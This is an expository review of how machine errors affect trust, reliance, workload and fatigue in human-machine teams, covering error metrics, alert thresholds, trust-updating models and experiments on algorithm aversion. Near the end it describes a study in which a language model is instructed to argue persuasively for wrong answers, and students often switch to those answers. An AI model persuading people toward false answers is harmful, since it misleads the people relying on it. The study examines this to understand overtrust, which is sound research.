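# Machine errors in human-machine teams: their effect on trust, workload and fatigue, and when the team does worse than without the machine

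## What machine errors can do to a human-machine team

A human-machine team consists of one or more people and one or more machines that depend on each other to do a shared task. The machine may be a robot, an alarm, an autopilot or a program that gives advice. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have examined such teams for decades in cockpits, control rooms and factories, and more recently in work with AI systems. All these machines make mistakes, which people have to notice, correct or live with. How people handle the mistakes decides whether a machine that is usually right improves the work or makes it worse.

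Some machine errors are easier for people to notice than others. A drone operator watches live video while a target detector, a program that searches the picture, marks what may be vehicles. The detector sometimes marks a shadow, and sometimes misses a vehicle that the operator may never learn about. A factory worker assembles gearboxes with a robot arm that fetches parts and holds them in place. The arm occasionally brings the wrong part, which the worker can see, or stops for an obstacle that does not exist. An office worker asks a language model, an AI system that writes text, to draft a report for a client, and checks the draft before it goes out. The draft reads well, but one of its figures is wrong.

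Ben Shneiderman argues that calling a person and a machine a "team" misleads users about what software can do, and that "supertool" would be more honest. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), an expert committee's study for the US Air Force, discusses his objection but keeps "team" because the word draws attention to how the members depend on each other. The committee thought the person should generally have authority over the machine, and did not use "team" to mean that the two are equals.

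### Trust, use, workload and fatigue

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" where the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is an attitude, so it does not always determine whether someone uses the machine. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on, and an office worker may distrust a language model but use it because a manager insists.

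Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Lee and See add that trust has poor resolution when large changes in the machine's capability barely change it, and low specificity when the person holds one opinion of the whole system even though some of its functions work better than others. For example, an office worker whose trust in a language model is about right overall can still make mistakes by trusting its arithmetic as much as its grammar.

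Compliance means acting on the machine's alert or advice. Reliance means taking no action because the machine reports no problem, or leaving it to work unsupervised. (Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly, for any use of automation.) *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* measures compliance as the share of the aid's "target present" reports after which the screener also rejected the bag, and reliance as the share of its "target absent" reports after which the screener passed the bag. Both measures count agreement, so a screener who would have rejected the bag without the aid still adds to the compliance score.

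Workload is the mental demand a task places on a person at a given time. Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland, who developed the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, defined it as the cost to a person of reaching a particular level of performance, a definition that *Survey and Synthesis of State of the Art in Driver Monitoring* adopts. So two drone operators can find the same number of vehicles under very different workloads. Researchers have not settled on one definition, and Rey-Becerra, Tegtmeier and colleagues (2026), in *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*, cite a count of more than 60.

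"Stress" has two meanings. The international standard ISO 10075-1 uses it for everything outside a person that affects them mentally, and calls the immediate effect inside the person "strain". Most people, and many questionnaires, use "stress" for the tension someone feels, which the standard would class as strain. Fatigue is a decline in a person's capacity or willingness to exert effort after sustained work. Hinss, Brock and Roy (2022), in *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, distinguish mental fatigue from time on task, which is how long the person has been doing the task. The two are hard to separate in experiments that tire people with one long task.

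The evidence is against measuring one of these things and inferring the rest. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had 72 students steer a simulated ship to avoid collisions, using an aid whose turn advice was right 87.5% of the time. The correlation between students' rated trust and their compliance was 0.45, so trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in compliance. They also cite a meta-analysis (a pooled statistical analysis of many studies) by Patton and Wickens, in which people who trusted automation more did not reliably depend on it more. Changes in the machine's reliability affected trust more than twice as much as they affected behaviour.

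Bodily signals are not an easy way to measure how machine errors affect people. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study of military human-machine teams, lists brain activity and facial expression among the measures of trust, alongside questionnaires and observed behaviour. In a simulator mission described in *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation*, 14 experienced F-16 pilots rated their mental effort higher as the mission went on, but brain, heart and skin measurements explained only 2.2% of the variance in rated workload. A team that wants to know whether machine errors are tiring its people has to measure fatigue, because a low trust score does not show whether they are tired.

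### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the field its terms for poor use of machines. Misuse is overreliance on a machine, which leads people to make biased decisions or fail to monitor the machine. Disuse is neglecting or underusing a machine that could have helped. They named false alarms as the common cause of disuse, and traced many of these alarms to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is.

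Lee and See connect these problems to the calibration of trust, because overtrust may lead to misuse and distrust to disuse. Their example of disuse comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automatic controllers and the mills lost part of the benefit. The drone operator who stops looking at the detector's marks after a morning of false alarms from shadows also loses a benefit, if the detector is still good enough to help.

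Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse of automation, for which the user is not to blame. Designers and managers abuse automation when they automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who must work with it, leaving them whatever the machine cannot do. An example would be an office that requires staff to start every document from an AI draft without considering how long the checking takes. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so retraining the operator may be the wrong remedy.

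### How errors could tire people and spoil the work

The usual worry is that frequent machine errors lower the person's trust, which leads to more cross-checking. Cross-checking means looking at the underlying information before accepting or rejecting the machine's output. It raises workload, sustained workload tires the person, and task performance drops. This sequence is plausible, but the evidence for its separate steps comes from different studies, and a person can depart from it at several points.

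The least controversial effect of machine errors is that they lower trust. Dreslin and Baweja, in *Shoulda, Coulda, Woulda*, conclude from earlier research that trust falls as mistakes accumulate. In their own small survey, employees of a US national laboratory judged a language model's answers to 20 queries. One wrote that after so many wrong or "creepy" answers they could not trust the model. Another searched Google for independent evidence, a small example of the next step in the chain.

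Some research has measured how trust in a machine relates to checking it. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments that tracked where people looked. People who had more trust in the automation's performance looked at it less often. Trust based on how the automation works, or on what its designers intended, showed no such relation. This correlation does not prove that an error that lowers a person's trust will make that person look more often.

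More checking should increase workload, because it draws on the same limited attention as the main task. It also forces the person to switch between the two, which usually makes people slower and less accurate, as Hinss and colleagues explain. But the drone operator can also ignore the detector. In that case distrust leads to disuse, and the operator loses whatever help the detector gave but has no more workload than when working alone.

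If the workload stays high, fatigue is likely to follow. *Understanding mental fatigue and its detection* attributes mental fatigue to long periods of mental overload. *Supervised Classification of Operator Functional State Based on Physiological Data*, on piloting drone swarms, describes an intermediate state in which an operator keeps up performance only with very great mental effort. This state is generally brief and leads to fatigue. A team could therefore perform well in a short test but be unable to keep that up for a whole shift.

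The effect of fatigue on the work depends on how severe it is. Hinss and colleagues describe an experiment in which professional train drivers worked simulated eight-hour shifts. As they became moderately tired, they made more errors of commission, such as braking unnecessarily. When extremely tired, they stopped making those errors and instead failed to take necessary actions. In another experiment, prolonged work weakened deliberate attention but not the attention captured by a conspicuous signal. A tired drone operator might therefore still notice a flashing mark but search poorly in the unmarked part of the picture, where the targets missed by the detector are.

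### When trust stays too high

Errors can also do damage without lowering trust when nobody notices them. The standard example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Lee and See cite it alongside the crash of an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and failed to take manual control.

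According to the National Academies, people who oversee a decision aid are more likely to make an error when the aid has just recommended it. They are then no longer an independent check on the aid. In the ship simulation by Pharmer and colleagues, students followed the aid's turn advice 72% of the time when it was right and 68% of the time when it was wrong. In a second experiment with a less reliable aid, students followed right advice 75% of the time and wrong advice 57% of the time.

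This kind of failure is harder to see from outside because nobody complains, the work goes quickly and workload ratings may be low. An operator with a low workload can still be tired. Rey-Becerra and colleagues distinguish active fatigue, which comes from overload, from passive fatigue, which comes from the monotony of having too little to do. The six German power-grid dispatchers they interviewed described long quiet stretches of monitoring, and found the sudden change from calm to high pressure especially exhausting. Operators may therefore get tired whether the machine errs constantly or hardly ever.

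### Worse than what?

Calling a machine counterproductive means comparing the team with either the person working alone or the machine working alone. The team can do better than one and worse than the other.

Suppose a drone operator has to decide whether each of 100 objects is a vehicle. The operator alone gets 70 right, and a detector alone gets 90 right. When they work together, the operator makes the final decision and overrules the detector 16 times, 4 times when it was wrong and 12 times when it was right. The team therefore gets 90 + 4 − 12 = 82 right, which is 12 more than the operator alone but 8 fewer than the detector alone. The team would beat the detector only if the operator overruled it more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

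Real teams show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. On average, the teams did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64) but slightly worse than whichever was better, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

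Much depended on who was the stronger member. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people used the same interface, with an AI of the same accuracy, for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They hypothesize that this happens because people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. The pooled results fit this hypothesis. Teams did better than their stronger member alone when that member was the person (g = 0.46) and worse when it was the AI (g = −0.54). AI systems have improved greatly since 2023, so the machine is probably the stronger member in more tasks now. However, about 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options, so they are weaker evidence about tasks such as revising an office document.

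If law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the machine to work alone, the team should be compared with the person alone, since that is the practical alternative. This applies to the drone operator wherever the detector's marks could lead to an attack, because US policy requires human judgment over the use of force. The factory robot cannot assemble a gearbox by itself, so that team cannot be compared with the machine alone either. The office could send out the draft unchecked, so comparing the team with the machine alone makes sense there, provided the comparison counts the harm from errors that reach the client.

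Accuracy is also only part of the result. A team that is as accurate as the person alone still does worse if it takes twice as long or leaves the person exhausted. The National Academies warn that manual skills fade when a machine does the work, so the person's score without the machine can also fall over time. The machine may then look better each year partly because its users have become worse at working without it.

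### The questions to answer, in order

Someone who has to judge a particular team needs answers to these questions, and each answer depends on the ones before it:

1. How often is the machine wrong, in what proportion are its errors false alarms and misses, and how common is the thing it looks for?
2. When people see those errors, does their trust fall, and does it end up near what the machine deserves?
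3. What do they then do: ignore alerts, cross-check everything, or go on accepting output that is wrong?
4. What does that behaviour cost them in workload, stress and fatigue over a full working period?
5. Where is the break-even reliability for this task, below which people do worse with the machine than without it? Researchers often quote a figure of about 70% for diagnostic aids, but the number of machines one person supervises and the time each check takes may matter as much.
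6. In a trial with the people who will do the work, how does the team compare with the person alone and, where it is a real option, with the machine alone?
7. If the team does worse, would a change to the machine, the training or the division of work repair it, or should the organisation withdraw the machine?

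## Counting a machine's errors

A drone operator's detector either marks an object as a vehicle or leaves it unmarked. Marking a real vehicle is a hit, and marking anything else, such as a shadow, is a false alarm. Leaving a real vehicle unmarked is a miss, and leaving anything else unmarked is a correct rejection. The same four outcomes apply to any machine that either alerts or stays silent, from smoke alarms to baggage scanners.

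The standard measures of accuracy all come from counting these outcomes. In the formulas below, H, M, FA and CR are the numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | (H + CR) / (H + M + FA + CR) | Share of all cases the machine gets right |
| Hit rate | H / (H + M) | Share of real targets that set off an alert |
| False alarm rate | FA / (FA + CR) | Share of non-targets that set off an alert |
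| Positive predictive value | H / (H + FA) | Share of alerts that are true |
| Negative predictive value | CR / (CR + M) | Share of silences that are right |

Cazares (2015), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, argues that developers and operators look at different rows of this table. Developers want to know how the machine handles threats and harmless items, so they look at the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Operators see only the alert and want to know how likely it is to be right, so they need the predictive values. Cazares also warns that defence documents use "false alarm rate" loosely. It can mean the share of non-targets that set off an alert, the number of false alarms per hour, or something closer to the positive predictive value, so anyone comparing two machines should check which formula each supplier used.

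### When targets are rare

Suppose the detector examines 1,000 objects, of which 20 are vehicles, with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. It marks 18 of the 20 vehicles and 98 of the 980 other objects. It classifies 18 + 882 = 900 objects correctly, so its reliability is 90%. But the operator sees 116 marks, and only 18 of them (15.5%) are on vehicles. By contrast, 882 of the 884 unmarked objects (99.8%) are not vehicles.

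A detector that never marked anything would be useless, but its reliability would be 98%, higher than the working detector's, because it would be right about all 980 non-vehicles.

The low positive predictive value is mostly a result of how rare the vehicles are. If p is the share of cases that are real targets, then:

positive predictive value = (hit rate × p) / (hit rate × p + false alarm rate × (1 − p))

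If 2% of the objects are vehicles, 15.5% of the detector's marks are right, but if half the objects were vehicles, 90% of its marks would be. This matters for reading laboratory results because, as *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) points out, experimenters usually make targets more common than they are in real work. In its example, 40 of 100 cases are targets, the hit rate is 80% and the false alarm rate is 40%, so 57% of the alerts are true. With the same rates but only 2 targets in 100 cases, about 4% of the alerts would be true.

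The formula also reduces the amount of testing needed. Cazares suggests making half the test cases real threats, measuring the hit rate and false alarm rate, and then calculating the predictive values for the share of threats expected in the field. This works only if threats and non-threats are as hard to tell apart in the test as in the field.

### Moving the threshold

Many detectors calculate a score for each case and alert when the score passes a threshold. Signal detection theory treats the scores of targets and non-targets as two overlapping bell curves. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures how well the machine tells targets from non-targets. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues explain in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* that d′ usually depends on the technology and that users can do little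 to change it. The threshold is easy to move, but moving it reduces one kind of error while increasing the other.

The drone detector's 90% hit rate and 10% false alarm rate correspond to a d′ of about 2.56. The rounded counts below are for this detector at four thresholds, all with the same d′, followed by the detector that never alerts.

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Reliability | Positive predictive value |
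|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 1 | 176 | 82.3% | 9.7% |
| Original | 18 | 2 | 98 | 90.0% | 15.5% |
| High | 14 | 6 | 20 | 97.4% | 41.2% |
| Set for the most right answers | 8 | 12 | 3 | 98.5% | 72.7% |
| Never alerts | 0 | 20 | 0 | 98.0% | none |

Moving from the original threshold to the low one catches one more vehicle but adds 78 false alarms. Moving to the high one removes 78 false alarms but misses four more vehicles. The threshold with the best reliability misses more than half the vehicles. A supplier could therefore raise both reliability and positive predictive value without improving the detector. A detector with a d′ of 3.5 would be better, because it could catch the same 18 vehicles with about 13 false alarms instead of 98.

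The right threshold depends on how rare the targets are and what each error costs. Botzer and colleagues give the standard rule, which is to alert when the score is at least β times as likely to come from a target as from a non-target, where

β = (1 − p) / p × (value of a correct rejection − value of a false alarm) / (value of a hit − value of a miss)

For the drone detector, (1 − p) / p is 980 / 20 = 49. If only the number of right answers matters, the second fraction is 1 and β is 49, which gives the threshold that misses 12 vehicles. The original threshold has a β of 1, so it is the best choice only if missing a vehicle instead of detecting it is 49 times as bad as raising a false alarm instead of raising none.

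People are not good at finding this point by themselves. Botzer and colleagues ran two experiments in which participants set the threshold of an alarm for faulty products, knowing how common faults were and what each outcome was worth. No group found the best setting, but participants who also saw the predictive values came closest. This is a good reason to show those values to operators who can adjust the machine.

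### The Conflict Probe

Another weakness of reliability as a measure is that someone has to decide which cases without an alert count as correct rejections. The US Federal Aviation Administration faced this problem with its Conflict Probe, a program that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft may come too close. Controllers generally thought it gave too many false or unnecessary alerts, and the agency wanted to know whether it was accurate enough to add to the main radar display. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) compared the program's reliability with a criterion of 65%, taken from a meta-analysis of earlier experiments.

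The accuracy data came from engineers who had replayed recorded traffic from the Washington control centre. They shifted the flights in time to create conflicts, because controllers resolve most conflicts in real traffic before they happen. Two aircraft were in conflict if they were less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. The engineers counted every pair that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet as a case, which gave them about 17,000 cases. The probe hardly ever missed a conflict completely, so the engineers counted late warnings as misses.

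Most of these cases were easy. Two aircraft 24 miles apart with 3,000 feet between them would not worry a controller, but each time the probe gave no alert for such a pair, it counted as a correct rejection. Rein and colleagues therefore calculated reliability twice, first with all the correct rejections and then with none, as hits / (hits + misses + false alarms). They did the same for Chicago, where the engineers had set the boundary at 30 nautical miles and 5,000 feet.

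| Control centre | Reliability, all correct rejections | Reliability, no correct rejections | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington (best of 30 test runs) | 96.4% | 19.2% | 19.8% |
| Chicago | 94.8% | 24.4% | 24.5% |

The probe easily passed the 65% criterion by the first count and failed it badly by the second, though its warnings were the same. Rein and colleagues thought neither extreme was right. They argued that a silence should improve the score only if it gives the controller useful information, and that controllers should help decide which pairs of aircraft to include. Neither score was directly comparable with the 65% criterion, because some of the experiments behind it counted no correct rejections, while in others correct rejections made up as much as 95% of cases.

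The positive predictive value avoids this difficulty because it leaves out correct rejections. It also showed how much the engineers had improved the program. In Washington the old version gave about nine false alarms for every true alert, and the best new one gave about four. But the measure counts all false alarms as equally bad, even though a controller may want to hear about two aircraft that will pass just over 5 miles apart. When the engineers gave partial credit for such near-conflicts, the best positive predictive value in Washington rose to 34.8%.

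None of these figures measured whether the probe would help controllers. *Evaluations of Conflict Probe Alert Reliability Requirements* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016) tested this in a simulation with eight controllers. Technical problems made the alerts less reliable than planned, but the probe still improved performance when it was on the radar display. Controllers using the old version were annoyed by its many yellow alerts, which signal less direct conflicts than the red ones. The sample was small, but the results are better evidence about the probe's usefulness than either reliability score.

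Some machines do not have separate cases to count. Cazares gives the example of a vehicle that scans a road for buried bombs. If the developer divides the road into sections, the number of correct rejections depends on whether each section is 10 metres or 1 centimetre long. Cazares recommends reporting false alarms per hour or per kilometre instead. These rates would also suit a drone operator's continuous video.

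### Robots and generated text

A robot arm that fetches parts and a language model that drafts reports do more than alert or stay silent, so someone has to decide in advance what counts as a failure. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts three categories from research on human error. In a slip, the plan is right but the robot fails physically, for example by dropping the part. In a lapse, it stops making progress. In a mistake, it carries out the wrong plan, such as fetching the wrong part.

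Relying on users to report failures would undercount them. Violette and colleagues showed people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a disposable water bottle in the bin. In one video it threw away a reusable thermos instead, and 42% of the people who saw this thought it had succeeded. *RFM-HRI* (2026), which describes a dataset of medical robot failures, notes that users can also experience a failure when the robot is technically working correctly, because of a misunderstanding. A factory should therefore record what workers report and also have someone check a sample of the robot's work against a written definition of failure.

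The error rate of generated text depends on the unit counted. If a language model writes one draft report containing 40 figures and gets one figure wrong, its error rate is 2.5% by figure and 100% by draft. The rate by figure helps estimate how long checking will take, and the rate by draft shows how often a client would receive an error if nobody checked.

The definition also has to cover how the machine reached its answer and what happens when it declines to give one. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) count a correct answer based on invalid reasoning as a failure. They count a referral to a person as a success when the system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete. This is sensible for safety, but a language model that referred everything would have a perfect record and leave the office worker to write every report. Referrals therefore need their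 own count, just as a detector needs a hit rate as well as a false-alarm rate, because a detector that never alerts raises no false alarms.

Errors should be weighted by severity, so that an invented source counts more than a misspelt name. Pan and colleagues cite a government-commissioned report by Deloitte Australia that contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, apparently generated by AI. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give violations of a task's rules a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on severity. But a weighted average can hide the worst cases. In 100 drafts, eight minor errors have the same total weight as two very serious ones. Rabanser and colleagues therefore report safety separately instead of including it in their overall score.

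In the five experiments of *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people consistently found it harder to detect a model's misses than its false alarms. A log of errors reported by users will therefore overstate the share that are false alarms. When targets are rare, spot checks can easily overlook misses too. The drone detector left 884 objects unmarked, only two of which were vehicles, so a random sample of 100 would include neither vehicle almost four times out of five. Planting known targets is a more efficient way to measure misses.

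To measure recovery time, the log should show when the failure happened, when someone noticed it and when work returned to normal. If a robot brings the wrong gear, that counts as one failure whether the worker notices immediately and loses a few seconds, or notices after closing the gearbox and may lose an hour.

The number of times a machine fails means little unless we also know how much work it did. Pan and colleagues analysed disengagements, in which a self-driving car leaves autonomous mode, on California roads from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo reported 224 disengagements and Zoox 58, but Waymo's cars drove so much further that their rate was 0.083 per 1,000 miles, about a seventh of Zoox's 0.593. For a language model, we could count failures per draft or per hour of use.

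**Clustering.** Ten wrong parts in a week could be ten separate errors or one wrongly filled bin. Estimates based on clustered failures are less certain than estimates based on the same number of independent ones. In the California data, Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month. But its monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent failures would have, and once Pan and colleagues allowed for this, they could not distinguish the trend from no change. An organisation that sees fewer errors this month should make the same allowance before concluding that the machine has improved.

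Failures can also cluster by task. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 AI models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, by running each task five times. They calculated consistency as the average of (2s − 1)² across tasks, where s is the share of a task's runs in which the model succeeded. Suppose two models each succeed 90% of the time on ten tasks. One always fails the same task and always succeeds at the rest, so its consistency is 1. The other fails each task in a tenth of its runs, so its consistency is 0.64. Even the recent models were only modestly consistent. Inconsistency makes more work for the person checking. If a language model always gets currency conversions wrong, an office worker can do those by hand, but if its errors could be anywhere, the worker has to check the whole draft.

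## How trust falls after errors, and whether it falls far enough

People who work with a machine rarely see all of its errors. A drone operator judges a detector by which of its marks turned out right or wrong, and an office worker judges a language model by the mistakes that were discovered. Their trust moves towards the performance they see, quickly at first and then more slowly. It can settle too low because people usually give more weight to the failures they notice than to the successes, or too high because they count the failures they miss as successes.

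### A rule for updating trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe this process with two running totals, α for good experiences with the machine and β for bad ones:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a weight s to α, and each failure adds a weight f to β. The starting totals represent what the person expected before using the machine. (In the full model trust is a probability distribution, and this formula gives its average.)

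Suppose a drone operator starts with α = 3 and β = 2, so trust is 0.60, and a failure weighs twice as much as a success, so s = 1 and f = 2. With these illustrative numbers, ten trials with a detector that is right 90% of the time, and ten with one that is right 60% of the time, might go like this:

| Trial | 90% detector | Trust | 60% detector | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.60 | | 0.60 |
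| 1 | right | 0.67 | right | 0.67 |
| 2 | right | 0.71 | wrong | 0.50 |
| 3 | right | 0.75 | right | 0.56 |
| 4 | right | 0.78 | right | 0.60 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.64 | wrong | 0.50 |
| 6 | right | 0.67 | right | 0.54 |
| 7 | right | 0.69 | wrong | 0.47 |
| 8 | right | 0.71 | right | 0.50 |
| 9 | right | 0.73 | wrong | 0.44 |
| 10 | right | 0.75 | right | 0.47 |

The better detector's only failure takes 14 points off the operator's trust, and it needs seven successes to win them back. If a detector with reliability r carries on at the same rate, trust settles at

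(r × s) / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

Trust settles at 0.82 for the 90% detector and 0.43 for the 60% detector. Both values are too low if trust means the operator's estimate of how often the detector is right. With equal weights, trust would settle exactly at the detector's reliability.

Suppose the operator notices only half of the 60% detector's errors and takes the rest for successes. The detector then seems to be right 80% of the time, and trust settles at 0.67. That is too high for a detector that is right 60% of the time, even though the operator overreacts to every error they notice.

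The timing of a failure also affects how much trust falls. In the example, a failure on the first trial would lower trust by 17 points and one on the tenth by only 11, because by then the operator has more experience to set against it. But trust after ten trials would be 0.75 either way, so a questionnaire at the end would miss the early loss. Similarly, Munjal Desai and colleagues found in 2013 that people operating a partly autonomous robot lost trust in it when its reliability dropped early in a run, but a questionnaire after the run did not show the loss. Their 2012 experiment had shown that drops in reliability changed both trust and how often operators switched the robot's autonomy on or off.

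Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who flew four simulated drones while checking the drones' pictures for threats. The threat detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and people rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most of them, failures affected trust more than successes did. Given each person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, the model predicted the others with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. It did not fit some people whose trust swung widely throughout, or four who reported very low trust almost all the time.

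The model also treats all failures alike, but a robot arm that hits a worker's hand will probably reduce trust more than one that brings the wrong gear. A larger f for severe failures would account for this. The apparent ease of the task also matters. An operator who sees the detector mark an empty field as a truck is likely to doubt it more than one who sees it confuse a truck with a shed, because no person would make the first mistake.

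### Seven machines of different accuracy

In *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?*, Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues (2019) tested how well trust follows a machine's accuracy when people learn the result every time. Thirty people, mostly students, did simulated quality control in a glass factory. A light came on when the machine judged a glass to be faulty. Participants could not see the glass, so they had only the light to help them decide whether to pass or examine it. They then learned whether the glass was faulty, rated their trust from 1 to 7 and estimated the machine's accuracy so far. Each person worked with seven machines in random order, for 30 trials each. The machines' accuracy ranged from 30% to 90% in steps of ten points.

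After one trial, people trusted all seven machines about equally. By the fifth trial, the more accurate a machine was, the more people trusted it on average, and by the 25th, average trust had stopped changing. People's final estimates of accuracy were close to the truth for the three best machines but off by more than ten points for the worst ones. Trust grew in machines that were more than about 70% accurate and fell in those that were less accurate.

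The 70% threshold that Yu and colleagues recommend to designers is better understood as the point where the machines did about as well as their participants had expected. Under the updating rule, trust rises when it starts below the level at which it will settle. With the numbers in the drone example, the turning point is 75% reliability, and it would be higher for an operator who expected more. The participants in the glass factory had just trained with a machine that was always right, which may have raised their expectations.

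Machines that were right less than 70% of the time could still be useful. People could not see the glasses, so following a machine that was right 60% of the time was better than tossing a coin. Even the 30% machine was useful to anyone who did the opposite of what the light suggested, because they would have been right 70% of the time.

### Abandoning a machine that errs

The people in the glass factory had no judgment of their own to use in place of the machine. People who have that alternative may stop using a machine even when it performs better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed this in *Algorithm Aversion*, using five studies with 2,367 participants.

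In the first study, 361 people used application data to forecast the class percentile of students on a business degree. First, some saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model alongside the true results, others made 15 forecasts themselves and saw how they had done, and the rest did both or neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

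People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it would have earned them an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results, and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. People made larger errors than the model, but seeing those errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

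People who had seen the model's results were also less likely to choose it in a task where it was much better than people. Participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and made 90% to 97% more error than the model. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. The effect also appeared when people chose between the model's forecasts and another person's.

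The fall in confidence may have been justified. In the first study the model came within five percentiles of the truth only about 18% of the time, so anyone who had expected precision was right to think less of it. People's mistake was to mark the model down for its errors while excusing their own. After seeing the model, they were about equally confident in it and in themselves, and most people who were equally confident in both chose the person.

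*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. This is compatible with the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human forecasts. Researchers often cite the Dietvorst studies as proof that people dislike algorithms in general, but Logg and colleagues object that the studies are about the effect of seeing an algorithm err.

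It is less clear why people excuse themselves and not the machine. Dreslin and Baweja suggest that people expect a computer to be right every time, and that blaming it relieves them of guilt. They also think people forgive colleagues who show that they want to improve. These explanations are plausible but rest on a review of three earlier papers and comments from eight people.

Having to use the model for every forecast or for none probably contributed as well. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A research review in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) also links stronger aversion to subjective tasks and high-risk decisions.

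### Following a machine that has failed

Other experiments found the opposite. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had people interact with a home robot that behaved either correctly or faultily and then made unusual requests. Forty people came one at a time to a house, supposedly to have lunch with a friend, and found only the friend's robot at home (companion paper, Salem 2015). People thought less of the faulty robot, but its faults made little difference to whether they did as it asked.

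In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested whether people would trust a robot in a staged emergency after seeing it make errors. The robot guided 26 people to a room, and half of them saw it navigate badly on the way. When artificial smoke appeared and a fire alarm sounded a few minutes later, all 26 followed the robot. The security writer Schneier quotes Georgia Tech's account of the study in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*. The researchers guessed that the robot had become an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. In their earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

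Neither experiment proves that people still trusted the robot after its errors. Someone in a smoke-filled corridor may follow a robot they distrust because they don't know what else to do, and a guest may go along with a friend's strange robot out of politeness. Whether they trusted it may matter little for the team's safety, since they followed a faulty machine's instructions either way.

### When nobody reveals the errors

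Studies with language models suggest that, more generally, trust may stay too high because people often never learn that the advice was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The main measure was how often students switched to its answer on that last question.

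| Experiment | Adviser right on all four | Right on two | Right on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: students learned the right answers | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: students did not learn them | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: students learned the right answers | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: students did not learn them | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Students who learned the right answer after each conversation adjusted to the adviser's record, though not completely. In the first experiment, 61% of them still gave in to an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference. The third experiment is the strongest evidence because it randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not. Its last question was also one that students had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

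Trust mostly started high and fell if the adviser proved unreliable. Even without feedback, people were somewhat resistant to false answers. On the first question of the second experiment, where students were very sure of their own answers, the adviser persuaded them 88% of the time when it was right and 54% of the time when it was wrong. But rejecting a false answer did not make them warier of the adviser later.

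In earlier experiments with human advisers, people could judge an adviser's quality without feedback. In one, people guessed the years of historical events with the help of an adviser's guesses. Jones and colleagues note that very poor guesses, such as 1450 for the signing of the US constitution, may have revealed which advisers were bad. A language model's fluent explanation can make a poor answer look less obviously wrong.

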